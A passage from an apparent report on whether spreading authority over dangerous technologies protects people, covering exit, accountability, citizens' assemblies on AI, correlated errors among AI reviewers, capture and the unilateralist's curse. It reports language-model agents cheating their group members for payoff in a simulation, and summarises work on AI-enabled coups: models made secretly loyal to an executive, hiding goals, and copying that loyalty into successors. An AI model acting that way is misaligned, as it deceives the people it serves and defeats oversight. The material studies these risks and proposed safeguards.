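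A leader may also fear that members will leave together. Suppose a group of thirty is well organised, and cheating brings a 50% chance that all twenty-nine members walk out when the term ends. The leader could expect to gain about £238 by cheating every one of them, but lose about £285 from having to pay the whole fee herself, so one large group can have an honest leader. Strikes rely on the same principle, and so do elections, in which voters can withdraw their support all at once. The model's case for small groups is therefore good where members can act only one by one, but much weaker where they can organise.

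### Thirty language models and a Chilean fishery

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then ran the game ten times with thirty AI agents, each a separate copy of GPT-6 Luna, a small language model. The runs formed five matched pairs. In each pair, one run began with a single agent leading all the others, and the second began with every agent independent. Each run lasted twenty terms of five rounds. The rules forced every cheated member to leave when the term ended. Under the chosen settings, the formulas allowed groups of three to seven.

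The researchers counted a term as polycentric if at least two groups of the permitted size existed at the same time. This was true of 117 of the 200 terms, 55 after a centralised start and 62 after an independent one. But the groups never became stable. The lower fee drew agents into large groups, some with as many as fourteen members. Leaders then cheated, members left, and new groups formed around the same leaders or different ones.

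Leaders took most of the benefit. After a centralised start, they captured 104% of the gains from sharing the fee, so the members as a group would have done better alone. After an independent start, the leaders' share was 92%. Leaders also cheated less often after an independent start, taking money from members 42% of the time once the first term was over, compared with 53% after a centralised start.

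The certainty that members would leave failed to deter cheating because leaders could find replacements. The formula treats a departure as a permanent loss, but in the simulations other agents could join and former members could often return later. GPT-6 Sol, a larger model, was given the same decisions. The two models volunteered to lead almost equally often, in 97% and 99% of cases. In 1,988 matched situations, however, Sol chose to start cheating at least one more member 42% of the time and Luna 32%. Even in groups of three to seven, the rates were 31% and 21%. Where only Sol cheated, its written explanations mostly concerned replacing lost members, while Luna's concerned the higher fees that would follow, though such explanations may not reveal what caused a choice.

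These results depend heavily on the game's rules. Every agent had instructions to maximise its own payoff. Agents couldn't talk to each other or see how other leaders treated their members, so no leader could earn a public reputation. There were also only five pairs of runs, and Sol judged only situations that Luna's choices had produced, so nobody knows how a society of Sol agents would develop. Still, the simulations expose a weakness in exit that also applies to people, since a landlord with a long waiting list has little to fear from a tenant who threatens to move out.

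For evidence about people, the paper cites an experiment on Chilean fisheries, reported in *The endogenous formation of common pool resource coalitions* (Chávez, Murphy and colleagues, 2023). The participants were university students and fishers whose associations hold rights to particular fishing grounds. They could form coalitions to defend a shared resource, and members could pay to watch for poachers, whom the government would then penalise.

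When monitoring was cheap, the fishers often formed a single coalition that included everyone. Their coalitions were significantly smaller when monitoring was unavailable. They also tended to be smaller when monitoring was more expensive, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Coalitions reduced total harvesting effort and generally raised their members' earnings. The students formed fewer and smaller coalitions, seldom paid for monitoring even when it was profitable, and on average earned no more than they would have with open access.

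The experiment suggests that the size of a group depends on how well its members can monitor. This complicates the case for many centres, because the fishers often responded to good monitoring by forming a single large group. But the members were watching for outsiders, so the experiment doesn't test whether the threat of departure keeps a leader honest.

### When nobody can leave

The α in the model combines the chance that a member notices the cheating with the chance that she then leaves. If a danger could reach everyone on Earth, she has no chance of leaving, even if she notices the cheating. That makes α zero, so under the formula, no group of any size can be honest.

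In such cases, exit also protects only members, although outsiders are at risk too. A customer who dislikes an AI company's safety record can cancel her subscription, and the company loses the fee. But she remains as exposed to its systems as before, as are the millions of people who never subscribed. A state can likewise withdraw from a treaty on dangerous viruses and remain within reach of the viruses. Competition for members gives a leader some reason to treat members well but no reason to care about outsiders, and she may even attract members by letting them push risks onto other people.

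People who can't leave need some form of voice, and for that they must know whom to address.

### Who answers when many decide

Suppose a new medical device injures patients. A standards committee designed the safety test, a private laboratory ran it, an agency approved the device based on the laboratory's report, and a hospital followed the manufacturer's instructions. Each can truthfully say that it did its part and relied on the others. The American political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a decision, outsiders struggle to find anyone they can hold responsible for it.

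Dividing a task can make it clearer who is responsible. A separate accident investigator has good reason to identify who made a mistake, whereas a single ministry that writes the test, runs it and approves the device can hide its own errors. Responsibility is least clear when several bodies share one task and nobody has settled which of them makes the final decision.

*Cooperative forms of governance* (Papadopoulos, 2003) examined the problems of democratic accountability that arise when policy is made cooperatively. The article *"Governance", democratic control and accountability* names four properties of policy-making in networks and at several levels that produce a deficit in democratic accountability. The first is low visibility, since voters can't punish a decision they never heard about. The second is a weak link to representative institutions, since a parliament may receive a finished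 bargain that it can't reopen without losing the whole deal. The third is the make-up of networks, many of whose members never stand for election. The fourth is the involvement of several levels, since local, national and European officials can each blame another level when all take part.

Private and expert bodies, such as the groups of engineers who write internet standards, have no electoral mandate. Their defence is that they know the subject and that anyone may refuse the standard, but that freedom is of little use once every supplier has adopted it. Expertise is a good reason to let specialists decide how long a vaccine keeps at room temperature, but a poor reason to let them decide how much danger the public should accept in return for faster research, because people with the same facts can reasonably disagree about that.

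Critics of networks sometimes compare them with an idealised parliament. In practice, a voter has one vote every few years to judge a government's record on everything from taxes to laboratory safety, and she can't use it to dismiss the official who approved a particular device. But she can help to dismiss that official's political superiors, whereas people outside a private standards committee usually can't help to remove its members.

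### Four ways to make a network answer

A body is accountable to people if they can demand an explanation from it, judge that explanation and impose a consequence. The usual remedies provide different parts of this accountability.

If a committee has to publish its minutes, votes and evidence, journalists and rival bodies can check its reasoning. They still can't overturn the decision, and some details of a dangerous technology aren't safe to publish. Steffek (2008) observed that a growing number of writers used "public accountability" as an umbrella term for many mechanisms, and that only a minority, including Papadopoulos (2007) in *Problems of democratic accountability in network and multi level-governance*, still used it to mean citizens' opportunity to monitor governance critically.

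Campaign groups and charities can do some of the judging for people who have no time to read the minutes of meetings. Hüller and Kohler-Koch (2010), in *Analysing the Democratic Credentials of the 'Accountability Web' in European Multilevel Governance*, examined the hopes that such organisations in the European Union will either bind decision-makers directly to citizens or substitute for that bond. In either case, somebody must then ask to whom the organisations themselves answer.

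A right of appeal adds a consequence, since a company whose application fails can ask a court to quash the decision. A patient can also sue over an injury. Courts are much less useful to millions of people who each face a tiny chance of catastrophe, because none of them can yet point to an injury, and a judgment after the catastrophe would come too late.

Elected bodies can supply all three parts. A parliament can summon a network's members, reject their report, cut their budget, replace public appointees or pass a law that overrides them. This is probably the strongest way to restore accountability, but it partly centralises the arrangement by placing one body above the others. It is also hard to do between states, because each parliament can hold only its own government's delegates to account.

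### Citizens' assemblies on AI

Another way to give people a voice is to choose a small group of them by lot, let them question experts and ask what they recommend. The AI Center of EPFL, a Swiss federal technology institute in Lausanne, organised an assembly of this kind with the University of Geneva in November 2025. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected residents of French-speaking Switzerland, of whom 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 offered to attend. They drew 40 people from these volunteers, weighting the lottery so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and politics.

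The weighting mattered because volunteers weren't typical. People with a university-level education made up 44% of those who answered the questionnaire and 49% of the volunteers, but 38% of the final group. People on the political right made up 11% of those who answered and 7% of the volunteers, and the draw raised their share only to 8%. Weighting can't correct for the nine in ten who never replied, some of whom may have felt they knew too little about AI.

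The assembly met for four days over two weekends. Members heard from experts and two national politicians, sorted their concerns into eight groups, narrowed these to five and voted on the final wording. Their 20 proposals included a new federal office to set AI strategy, a separate, independent body to audit compliance with ethical standards, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.

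In the earlier questionnaire, 31% of respondents gave the Swiss government the main responsibility for governing AI. Another 17% chose independent oversight bodies, 7% international organisations and 6% technology companies, while 27% didn't know. People who trust their own government more than the alternatives may not think that spreading its authority makes it more democratic.

The 39 members who completed a survey at the end rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11 and, on average, viewed AI more favourably than before. Both findings need some caution, because a professor from the AI Center had given the introductory lecture, the centre had helped to pay for the assembly, and one proposal called for lasting research funding and named EPFL as a possible recipient. Members can't easily tell what a speaker has left out, even if they can tell whether she is courteous and hears out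 objections. An organiser with no stake in AI research would have been a better choice.

Other recent exercises have been larger, though not always more independent. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a forum in November 2025 at which 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, collaborated on it. Participants preferred to use agents for low-risk tasks, but were open to medical and financial uses with safeguards such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed AI regulation a month earlier. The lab compared them with control groups of 273 and 67, which can help to separate the effect of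 deliberating from changes that would have happened anyway. The Swiss survey could not do this.

Choosing a group by lot helps participation because it gives ordinary people a place that lobbyists can't buy. It does much less for accountability, since nobody outside can vote the members out and the authorities can usually ignore them. The Swiss organisers offered their results only as a basis for further discussion. About 150 randomly selected EU citizens gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democracy and technology, as The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports, and the Commission promised only that the recommendations would inform its work. An Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A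 parliament that sets up an assembly can bind itself to debate and vote on the results, which would give the recommendations more force.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposed an assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both national governments and the companies that build the most capable AI models. This would give a voice to people who can't escape a global risk and whose own governments have little influence over it. But governments have the courts and police that could make a company slow down, so the assembly would still have to persuade governments to act.

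### Which claim holds without further help

Distributing authority supports only one of the three claims by itself, non-domination, and only where several bodies must consent to the same act or where people can leave easily and their departure would hurt those who govern them. Participation also needs reserved seats, money for those who can't afford to attend, or selection by lot. Accountability needs the most help, because it requires a published record of who decided what. It also requires someone whom the public can remove and who can overrule the other decision-makers, and no such person exists for dangers that cross borders.

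## Protection against the failure or capture of a central authority

A government that answers to its voters can still fail them. Its safety agency may miss a danger or stop working, a company or faction may take control of it, or its officials may in good faith choose a bad policy and apply it to everyone. Supporters of distributed authority argue that having several independent bodies protects against all three failures. The amount of protection depends largely on what those bodies have in common.

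### Backup overseers and shared causes

Suppose an agency reviews proposed experiments on viruses and overlooks 10% of the dangerous ones. The government adds two more agencies, any of which can stop an experiment. If each misses 10% and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three miss the same danger is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1%. One agency alone would let through one dangerous experiment in ten, while the three together would let through one in a thousand. The price is more false alarms, since any agency can also block a harmless experiment, though the government could reduce these by requiring two objections.

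Engineers call this kind of duplication redundancy, and it is much less effective when mistakes are related. Say that for 2% of dangerous experiments all three agencies go wrong for one shared reason, such as a faulty test that they all use. Each agency still misses 10% overall, made up of those 2 percentage points and about 8.2% of the remaining cases. The chance that all three miss a danger is now

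0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 0.0205,

or about 2%, twenty times as high as before. A fourth agency that used the same test would lower it only from 2.05% to 2.00%, and no number of extra agencies could bring it below 2%. Halving the shared cause would bring it down to about 1.1%.

A common-cause failure is the simultaneous failure of several safeguards for one shared reason. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission concludes from operating experience and risk assessments that such failures are a significant reason why safety systems at nuclear plants are unavailable. In 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima plant in Japan, and the tsunami that followed disabled nearly all of its emergency generators. The plant had plenty of spare generators, but most of them were within reach of the tsunami.

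Several overseers can fail together for reasons that are hard to see. Three agencies that send their samples to one laboratory will all receive its errors. If they run their own tests but rely on the same accident records, they will all overlook any kind of accident that nobody recorded. A shared funder can make them all reluctant to publish the same bad news, and a shared supplier's failure can disable all their software at once.

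Before the 2008 financial crisis, three large agencies rated bonds backed by American mortgages. The banks that issued the bonds paid for the ratings, and all three agencies underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once. Three top ratings therefore gave an investor much less assurance than three independent ones would have.

Overseers who use AI models as reviewers face the same problem, because different models can make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark, tested fifteen models on legal questions. When models answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. All fifteen failed on the same 1.6% of questions. If each model had been wrong half the time, independently of the others, all fifteen would have failed together on only about one question in 33,000. A majority vote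 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Weaker models outvoting the best one may explain part of that gap. But if fifteen models were each right three quarters of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of three models from different companies on 568 forecasting questions. The errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they rise and fall in step, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. One of the models, GPT-4o, is now old, but better models may not make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors, as did models that shared a developer or a base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this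 Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, after accounting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce.

An agency should therefore prefer a second reviewer from a different developer, though this removes only part of the shared cause. It may have few developers to choose from. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88% of companies' use of language models through programming interfaces.

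Dividing a task among several bodies is different from duplicating it. If one agency inspects a laboratory, another analyses the samples and a third issues the warning, all three have to succeed. If each step fails 10% of the time, the warning fails to arrive about 27% of the time. The public would be safer with a single agency that failed at the whole job 10% of the time.

Extra overseers may also become less careful because each relies on the others, as the political scientist Scott Sagan warned in 2004 about guards at nuclear sites. If three otherwise independent agencies relaxed until each missed 25% of dangers, 1.6% of dangers would get past all three. That is about sixteen times as many as when the agencies were careful, but far fewer than one careful agency would miss alone. Sagan also worried that every additional guard is one more person who might steal the material.

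### Why a central authority is worth capturing

A company that captures a country's only licensing agency can get lenient treatment across the whole market. If that is worth £100 million to the company, it has reason to spend almost as much on lobbying, well-paid jobs for former officials or, if it is dishonest, bribes. If ten agencies each license products for a tenth of the market, capturing one is worth only £10 million. Capturing a central authority is worth much more when it also commands an army.

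James Madison considered this danger within a single government in *Federalist 51*, a 1788 essay supporting the proposed American constitution. He thought elections were the main control on rulers but not a sufficient one, so he wanted the people who run each branch of government to have both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. For example, a president who enjoys power has both the means and a motive to veto a bill that would weaken the presidency, so the arrangement doesn't require officials to be especially virtuous.

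Madison also argued that officials in one branch should depend as little as possible on another branch for their pay, because otherwise their independence would be "merely nominal". The constitution forbids Congress from cutting the salary of a sitting judge. Such dependence is the problem of the common funder again, because an agency can hardly check a ministry that sets its budget each year.

The mechanism fails when officials' ambitions coincide. A senator whose career depends on the president's popularity may gain more by giving up the Senate's powers than by defending them. A party that controls several branches can therefore cause them to fail together, even if the constitution separates them perfectly.

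The American political theorist Daniel Deudney extended this thinking to relations between states in *Bounding Power* (2007). He argued that anarchy and hierarchy both threaten people's security, because nothing restrains neighbours from attacking one another in anarchy and nothing restrains the ruler in hierarchy. His alternative, "negarchy", is an order in which members restrain one another and any common authority they create.

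In Deudney's theory, the need for such restraint grows as technology makes it easier for people to destroy one another. States separated by an ocean could once live without common restraints, but a nuclear missile can cross an ocean in about half an hour. Nuclear weapons also encourage hierarchy within states, because a decision to launch may have to be made too quickly for a parliament to debate it. Deudney therefore favored arms control that would restrain nuclear states without placing them under a world ruler. This falls between Kant's two options, which were a league that members can ignore and an inescapable universal state.

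His main historical example was the early United States, where the states gave up war and diplomacy among themselves but kept their militias and a great deal of authority. The arrangement kept the peace between them for over seventy years. It also left slaveholders free to dominate millions of people, and in 1861 the conflict over slavery led to a civil war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers. Mutual restraint among governments evidently does not protect people those governments exclude, and it can collapse over an issue members care about more than the union.

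### Seizing power with few helpers

People who want to seize a state have always needed others to help them. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Gorbachev and planned an assault on the Russian parliament, but elite troops refused to carry it out and the coup collapsed within three days. If a coup needs fifty officers and each independently has a 90% chance of obeying, the chance that all fifty obey is only about 0.5%. But officers watch one another and tend to join the side they expect to win, so the chance can be much higher. A few early refusals can also persuade the rest to refuse.

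*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking could remove the need for human cooperation in a coup. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with systems that obey only her. Ten thousand copies of one model would provide no more of a check than a single copy, because they would all follow any order that one of them followed.

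The head of an AI company might instead make its systems secretly loyal to himself and have them build the same loyalty into their successors, until armies and ministries were using systems loyal to him. Davidson and colleagues point to demonstrations of models that hide their goals until they can act on them. These demonstrations make a hidden loyalty plausible, but they don't establish that one could survive testing through several generations of models. Executives or officials could also keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a coup or hack into military robots. In the accompanying illustrative story, the United States merges its frontier AI work into one national project in 2030, and the project's director uses it to take over the country.

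In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI-enabled human power grabs*, Davidson said that industrialisation had helped democracy to emerge because it gave an advantage to countries whose people were free and well educated. AI could reverse this by making citizens less important to a country's competitiveness.

The proposed safeguards include audits for secret loyalties, openness about what AI systems can do, monitoring of their activities, and security that stops insiders from tampering with their training. Hadshar's article for 80,000 Hours, *Extreme power concentration*, adds training AI to follow the law, protecting whistleblowers, and writing contracts between companies and governments so that neither gains too much influence. She also suggests sharing the best systems with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors, when wider release isn't safe. This follows Madison's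 logic, because a legislature can't resist an executive whose tools are far better than its own. But Hadshar admits it isn't clear how much of the problem these measures would solve together, and Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many of them.

Much of the published criticism appears in the discussion beneath the report's summary. One reader pointed out that a human dictator might prevent AI systems from seizing power. If dictatorship would destroy a tenth of the future's value and an AI takeover nearly all of it, then anyone who puts the chance of an AI takeover above 10% might prefer the dictator. The one-tenth figure is an assumption. Someone replied that a person who stages a coup with AI has to trust it with great power, and can't easily recruit people to supervise it because most would oppose the coup. The attempt could therefore make an AI takeover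 easier.

Other readers worried that leaders who fear a coup might install their own allies at AI companies, and that hackers could take control of systems even if a small, trustworthy group ran them. Hadshar acknowledges that stronger government oversight of companies may similarly help officials to seize power themselves. She also discusses the strongest case for concentration, which is that a sole AI developer would have no competitors to race against, and that terrorists would find it harder to obtain a dangerous system that only one body held. She answers that other measures could reduce those risks, and that the struggle to become the sole developer could itself make everyone more reckless.

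Power that becomes concentrated may not stay that way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one must explain why the available means of correction would fail. Davidson and colleagues argue that strikes and mutinies lose their force once a ruler no longer needs the people who take part. This argument depends on AI that can replace most of a state's soldiers and officials, and no government yet runs its army that way. If several developers keep roughly equal systems, or if AI turns out less capable than the argument requires, a ruler would still need other people's cooperation.

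A milder form of exclusive access already exists. In 2026 Anthropic gave only selected partners, such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, access to Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws, so that they could repair their defences first. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a forum post, calls this sensible but objects that one private company decided, by its own criteria, who could prepare. The restriction probably reduced misuse, but it also left an important public decision to a company that the public can't remove.

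### One mistaken policy everywhere

A central authority can be honest and well run and still be wrong. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave one reason in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that good economic decisions require both scientific knowledge and knowledge of particular circumstances, such as which machine is idle or which ship has room for more cargo. Thousands of people each hold a little of this local knowledge, it changes constantly, and much of it is lost when officials turn it into statistics, so a planner can't collect it all in time. Prices let people adjust to circumstances they don't know about. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers who have never heard of the mine use less tin.

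Hayek's point about local knowledge applies to safety rules, but his solution, market prices, works less well there. A technician may know that her laboratory's airlock sticks in cold weather, which no national rulebook will mention. But her employer can't learn from any market price how much risk the airlock creates for strangers. A central body may also know more than local staff about rare dangers. A laboratory that has one serious accident every thirty years learns little from its own history, while an agency that receives reports from 300 such laboratories sees about ten accidents a year.

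Separate authorities can also try several policies at once. Imagine five possible policies, each with an independent 40% chance of working. A central authority that imposes one of them has a 40% chance of success. If five regions each try a different one, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92.

At first this does nothing for the average resident, who still has a 40% chance of living under a policy that works. The benefit comes when the other regions recognise the success and copy it. They gain nothing if the successful region keeps its results secret or if they are too proud to copy its policy.

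For decades, doctors in many countries told parents to lay babies on their fronts to sleep, which greatly raises the risk of cot death. Doctors in the Netherlands began advising against it in 1987, and cot deaths there fell. Britain launched a national campaign in 1991 and the United States followed in 1994. Because national authorities were independent, one country could change course first, but others took years to follow. These countries had initially made the same mistake because their doctors trusted much the same medical opinion.

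In 1932 the American judge Louis Brandeis praised federalism for letting a single state try an experiment "without risk to the rest of the country". Lax laboratory rules in one region don't meet that condition, because an escaped virus can also infect people in regions with stricter rules, and learning from the experiment can't undo irreversible harm.

Officials also learn little from trials when failures are rare. Suppose each laboratory has a 1% chance of a serious leak every year under one policy and a 2% chance under another. If five laboratories operate under each policy for ten years, there is a 22% chance that no leak occurs under either. Officials could then conclude that the policies are equally safe, although the annual risk of a leak is twice as high under the second.

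A central government can run trials itself, and these are sometimes more informative than comparing regions that choose their own policies, because such regions usually differ in other ways too. In the late 1990s Mexico's government introduced cash payments to poor families in some randomly chosen villages before others, which let researchers compare similar places. But a ministry can suppress an embarrassing result more easily when it tests its own programme than when another authority runs the trial.

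### One strong body or many weak ones

An agency with 200 inspectors can hire specialists in thirty fields, but if a government splits it into ten agencies of twenty, none of them can. Small police departments performed well in Ostrom's studies partly because larger agencies ran the crime laboratories and radio networks for them.

Small bodies may also be cheaper to capture. In the earlier example, control of the only licensing agency was worth £100 million to a company, so the company would lose money if capturing the agency cost £120 million. But if each of the ten smaller agencies costs only £5 million to capture, the company can control them all for £50 million and gain the same £100 million. Dividing an authority therefore deters capture only if the cost of capturing each part doesn't fall faster than the value of controlling it.

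Madison saw a similar weakness in small states. In *Federalist 51* he predicted that majority factions would repeatedly oppress Rhode Island's people if the state were on its own. He argued that a large republic has so many different interests that a majority would find it harder to unite to oppress the rest. His essay therefore supports one large government with internal divisions at least as much as it supports several small ones.

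The comparison also depends on how many agencies a captor must control. The table assumes that a strong agency has a 5% chance of being captured, that each of ten weak agencies has a 20% chance, and that the captures are independent.

| What the captor needs | Chance that the captor has it |
|---|---|
| The one strong agency | 5% |
| All ten weak agencies | 0.00001% |
| At least six of the ten | 0.6% |
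| Any one of the ten | 89% |

Even ten weak agencies give excellent protection against a captor who wants a product on the market if all ten must approve it, but they give almost none if approval from any one is enough for the whole market. In the European Union, for example, the maker of a medical device can choose among dozens of certification bodies and sell in every member state with a certificate from one. A shared cause changes the figures here too. If there is a 3% chance that one rich donor controls all ten agencies, the chance in the second row can't be lower than 3%.

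A government can divide power within one strong agency instead of creating many. Courts can overturn the agency's decisions, auditors can report directly to parliament, and term limits mean a company that has won over one director must soon start again with another. This keeps expertise and money together without giving any one person complete control. However, one party may be able to change all of these checks at once.

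Hungary's governing party won a two-thirds majority in parliament in 2010. It adopted a new constitution, enlarged the constitutional court and lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which forced out many senior judges. In 2012 the European Court of Justice, which the party did not control, ruled that the sudden change in the retirement age broke EU law. Hungary amended the rule, but many of the judges never returned to their old posts.

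## The danger that one actor among many causes a catastrophe

Judges and auditors can check the director of an agency because she can't act without them or because they can overrule her. But when many people can each act alone, adding more of them increases the danger, since the most mistaken or most malicious person decides for everybody. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia, imported a dozen or two European rabbits and released them, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Others could have done the same and hadn't, but their restraint made no difference once he had acted. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

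Spreading authority can therefore mean two opposite things. If five governments share authority over a risky experiment, the rule may be that all five must consent before anyone runs it, which lets each of them block it, or that any one of them may run it alone.

### The unilateralist's curse

Austin's rabbits are an example of the unilateralist's curse (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*). The curse arises when several people can each take an action that affects everyone. They all want what is best for everyone, but each judges the action alone, and some judge it too favourably. A harmful action therefore goes ahead if even one of them wrongly thinks it beneficial.

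If each of N people has an independent chance p of making that mistake, the chance that at least one of them makes it is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each person independently has a 10% chance of acting, the chance that at least one acts is 41% for five people and 88% for twenty. Bostrom and colleagues imagine twenty advanced countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth goes ahead because it thinks the benefits outweigh the harms, and the temperature falls for all of them.

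Economists have found a similar problem in auctions. When several companies bid for an oil field, the one that most overestimates how much oil it holds tends to win and pay too much. The winner bears that loss itself, whereas a person who wrongly releases a virus or publishes a weapon design spreads the loss over everyone.

Nobody in the model is selfish, and people underestimate the value of an action as often as they overestimate it. How often they approve a harmful action depends on how large the harm is compared with their typical error. If the harm equals one standard deviation of their errors, each person wrongly approves the action 16% of the time, and at least one person in a group of five does so 58% of the time. If the harm is three times as large, each person is wrong only about 0.1% of the time, and the chance that at least one of the five is wrong stays below 1%. Well-meaning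 people are therefore most dangerous when they can't easily tell harm from benefit, as with a technology that nobody has tried before.

### Five decision-makers under five rules

A k-of-n rule allows an action only if at least k of n decision-makers consent. Suppose that five decision-makers each approve 10% of harmful actions and 90% of beneficial ones, and that their mistakes are independent.

| Consent needed | Harmful action goes ahead | Beneficial action goes ahead |
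|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 41% | Almost 100% |
| Two | 8% | Almost 100% |
| Three | 0.86% | 99% |
| Four | 0.05% | 92% |
| All five | 0.001% | 59% |

With the same five bodies and the same judgement, the risk varies by a factor of about 40,000 depending on how many must consent. Requiring three consents instead of one removes nearly all the danger, with almost no downside.

Requiring four consents instead of three stops another 0.8% of harmful actions but also blocks another 7% of beneficial ones. If harmful and beneficial proposals are equally common, the stricter rule is worthwhile only when a harmful action does more than nine times as much damage as a beneficial one does good. Requiring unanimity instead of four consents is worthwhile only when the damage is more than 729 times the benefit. That could be true of an experiment that might start a pandemic, but it is unlikely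 for most research.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published an explanation in 1785 of why majority rule does well. His jury theorem applies when voters choose between a right and a wrong answer, each is right more than half the time, and their mistakes are independent. Under those conditions, a majority is more reliable than a single voter and becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of five is right 68% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each is right less than half the time, larger groups do worse. Bostrom and colleagues describe the unilateralist's curse as the reverse side of this theorem. A majority vote follows the middle judgement, which tends to be accurate. When anyone can act alone, the outcome depends on the most favourable judgement, which becomes more exaggerated as the group grows.

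The assumption that the bodies err independently is a strong one, since a single cause could mislead them all and defeat even a unanimity rule. But shared mistakes make the freedom to act alone less dangerous. If all five bodies always judged alike, a harmful action would go ahead 10% of the time under every rule, compared with 41% if they erred independently and any one could act. Differences in judgment therefore reduce the risk when the bodies must all agree, but increase it when any one may act alone.

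Vetoes produce the same curse in reverse. When all five bodies must consent, any one of them can block a beneficial action by mistake, and at least one does so 41% of the time. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can similarly veto a resolution, though vetoes often reflect national interests as well as honest disagreement about the common good.

### Whether people can restrain themselves

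Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people who could act alone make themselves less likely to do so. They might begin by sharing their evidence, but this may not produce agreement, and sometimes the evidence itself is dangerous.

People can also correct for the curse without talking to each other. Someone who thinks an action is worthwhile should ask why nobody else has taken it, since her decision matters only if the others have held back. In one worked example, where each person's estimate has a typical error of 1, each of two people should act only if she estimates the benefit to be above 0.54, and each of four only if she estimates it to be above 1. The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* similarly argues that whether the curse applies depends on how agents reason. But the correction requires each person to know roughly how many others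 could act and how unreliable everyone's judgement is, which few people would know about a new technology.

The simplest solution is for everyone to defer to one person. Even a rule that only the tallest person may decide would reduce the 41% in the table to 10%, because only one person's mistake would matter. A majority vote is better still. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could settle the safety questions together. The pause lasted until February 1975, when they agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in California. National laws can have the same effect within a country, but if each country decides separately, the country most favourable to an action is the most likely to allow it.

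Choosing the voters is also difficult. Suppose a hundred laboratories consider a method for making viruses more infectious, ninety decide it is too dangerous to learn, and ten learn it. A vote among the ten who can now use it leaves out almost everyone who judged it harmful. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge this bias and raise the possibility of including everyone the action would affect.

Bostrom and colleagues also concede that the principle might have done harm if people had followed it in the past. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably disagreed with doing so. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, relies on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember successful defiance better than failed defiance, and that deference to authority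 used to be so strong that the curse offset it.

Neither answer shows that people act alone too often today. Whether others can respond to an act matters more. Once Ellsberg published the papers, voters, courts and Congress could decide what to make of them, so his leak was itself a check on a secretive government. Nobody can respond that way to an engineered virus that has already spread. The case for conformity is therefore strong for irreversible physical acts and instructions that enable them, and much weaker for dissent and whistleblowing.

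### More holders, more chances of theft

Even people who would never misuse a dangerous material may fail to guard it. If one site has a 2% chance of a theft each year, and ten sites have the same chance independently, the chance that thieves rob at least one of them is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18,

or 18%. Over ten years it rises to 87%. To be as safe as the single site, the group would have to cut each site's yearly risk to about 0.2%, although ten small sites usually have less money for guards than one large one.

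Keeping more copies of something protects against loss but increases the risk of theft. A government should therefore store a vaccine in many places and a weaponised virus in as few as possible. This risk is greatest for information, because a thief can copy a file without removing it and the owner may not notice.

Some dangerous things can be divided instead of copied. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to split a secret, such as the key to an encrypted file, so that any three of ten pieces reveal it but any two reveal nothing. If each of ten holders has an independent 2% yearly risk of theft, the chance that thieves get three pieces in the same year is less than 0.1%. This is far safer than keeping one complete copy or ten, because no holder can use the secret alone. But the protection is lost when a laboratory puts the key together to do its work, because thieves then need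 to rob only that laboratory.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what would happen if a future technology made destruction much easier. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white, for beneficial inventions, or grey, for those with mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

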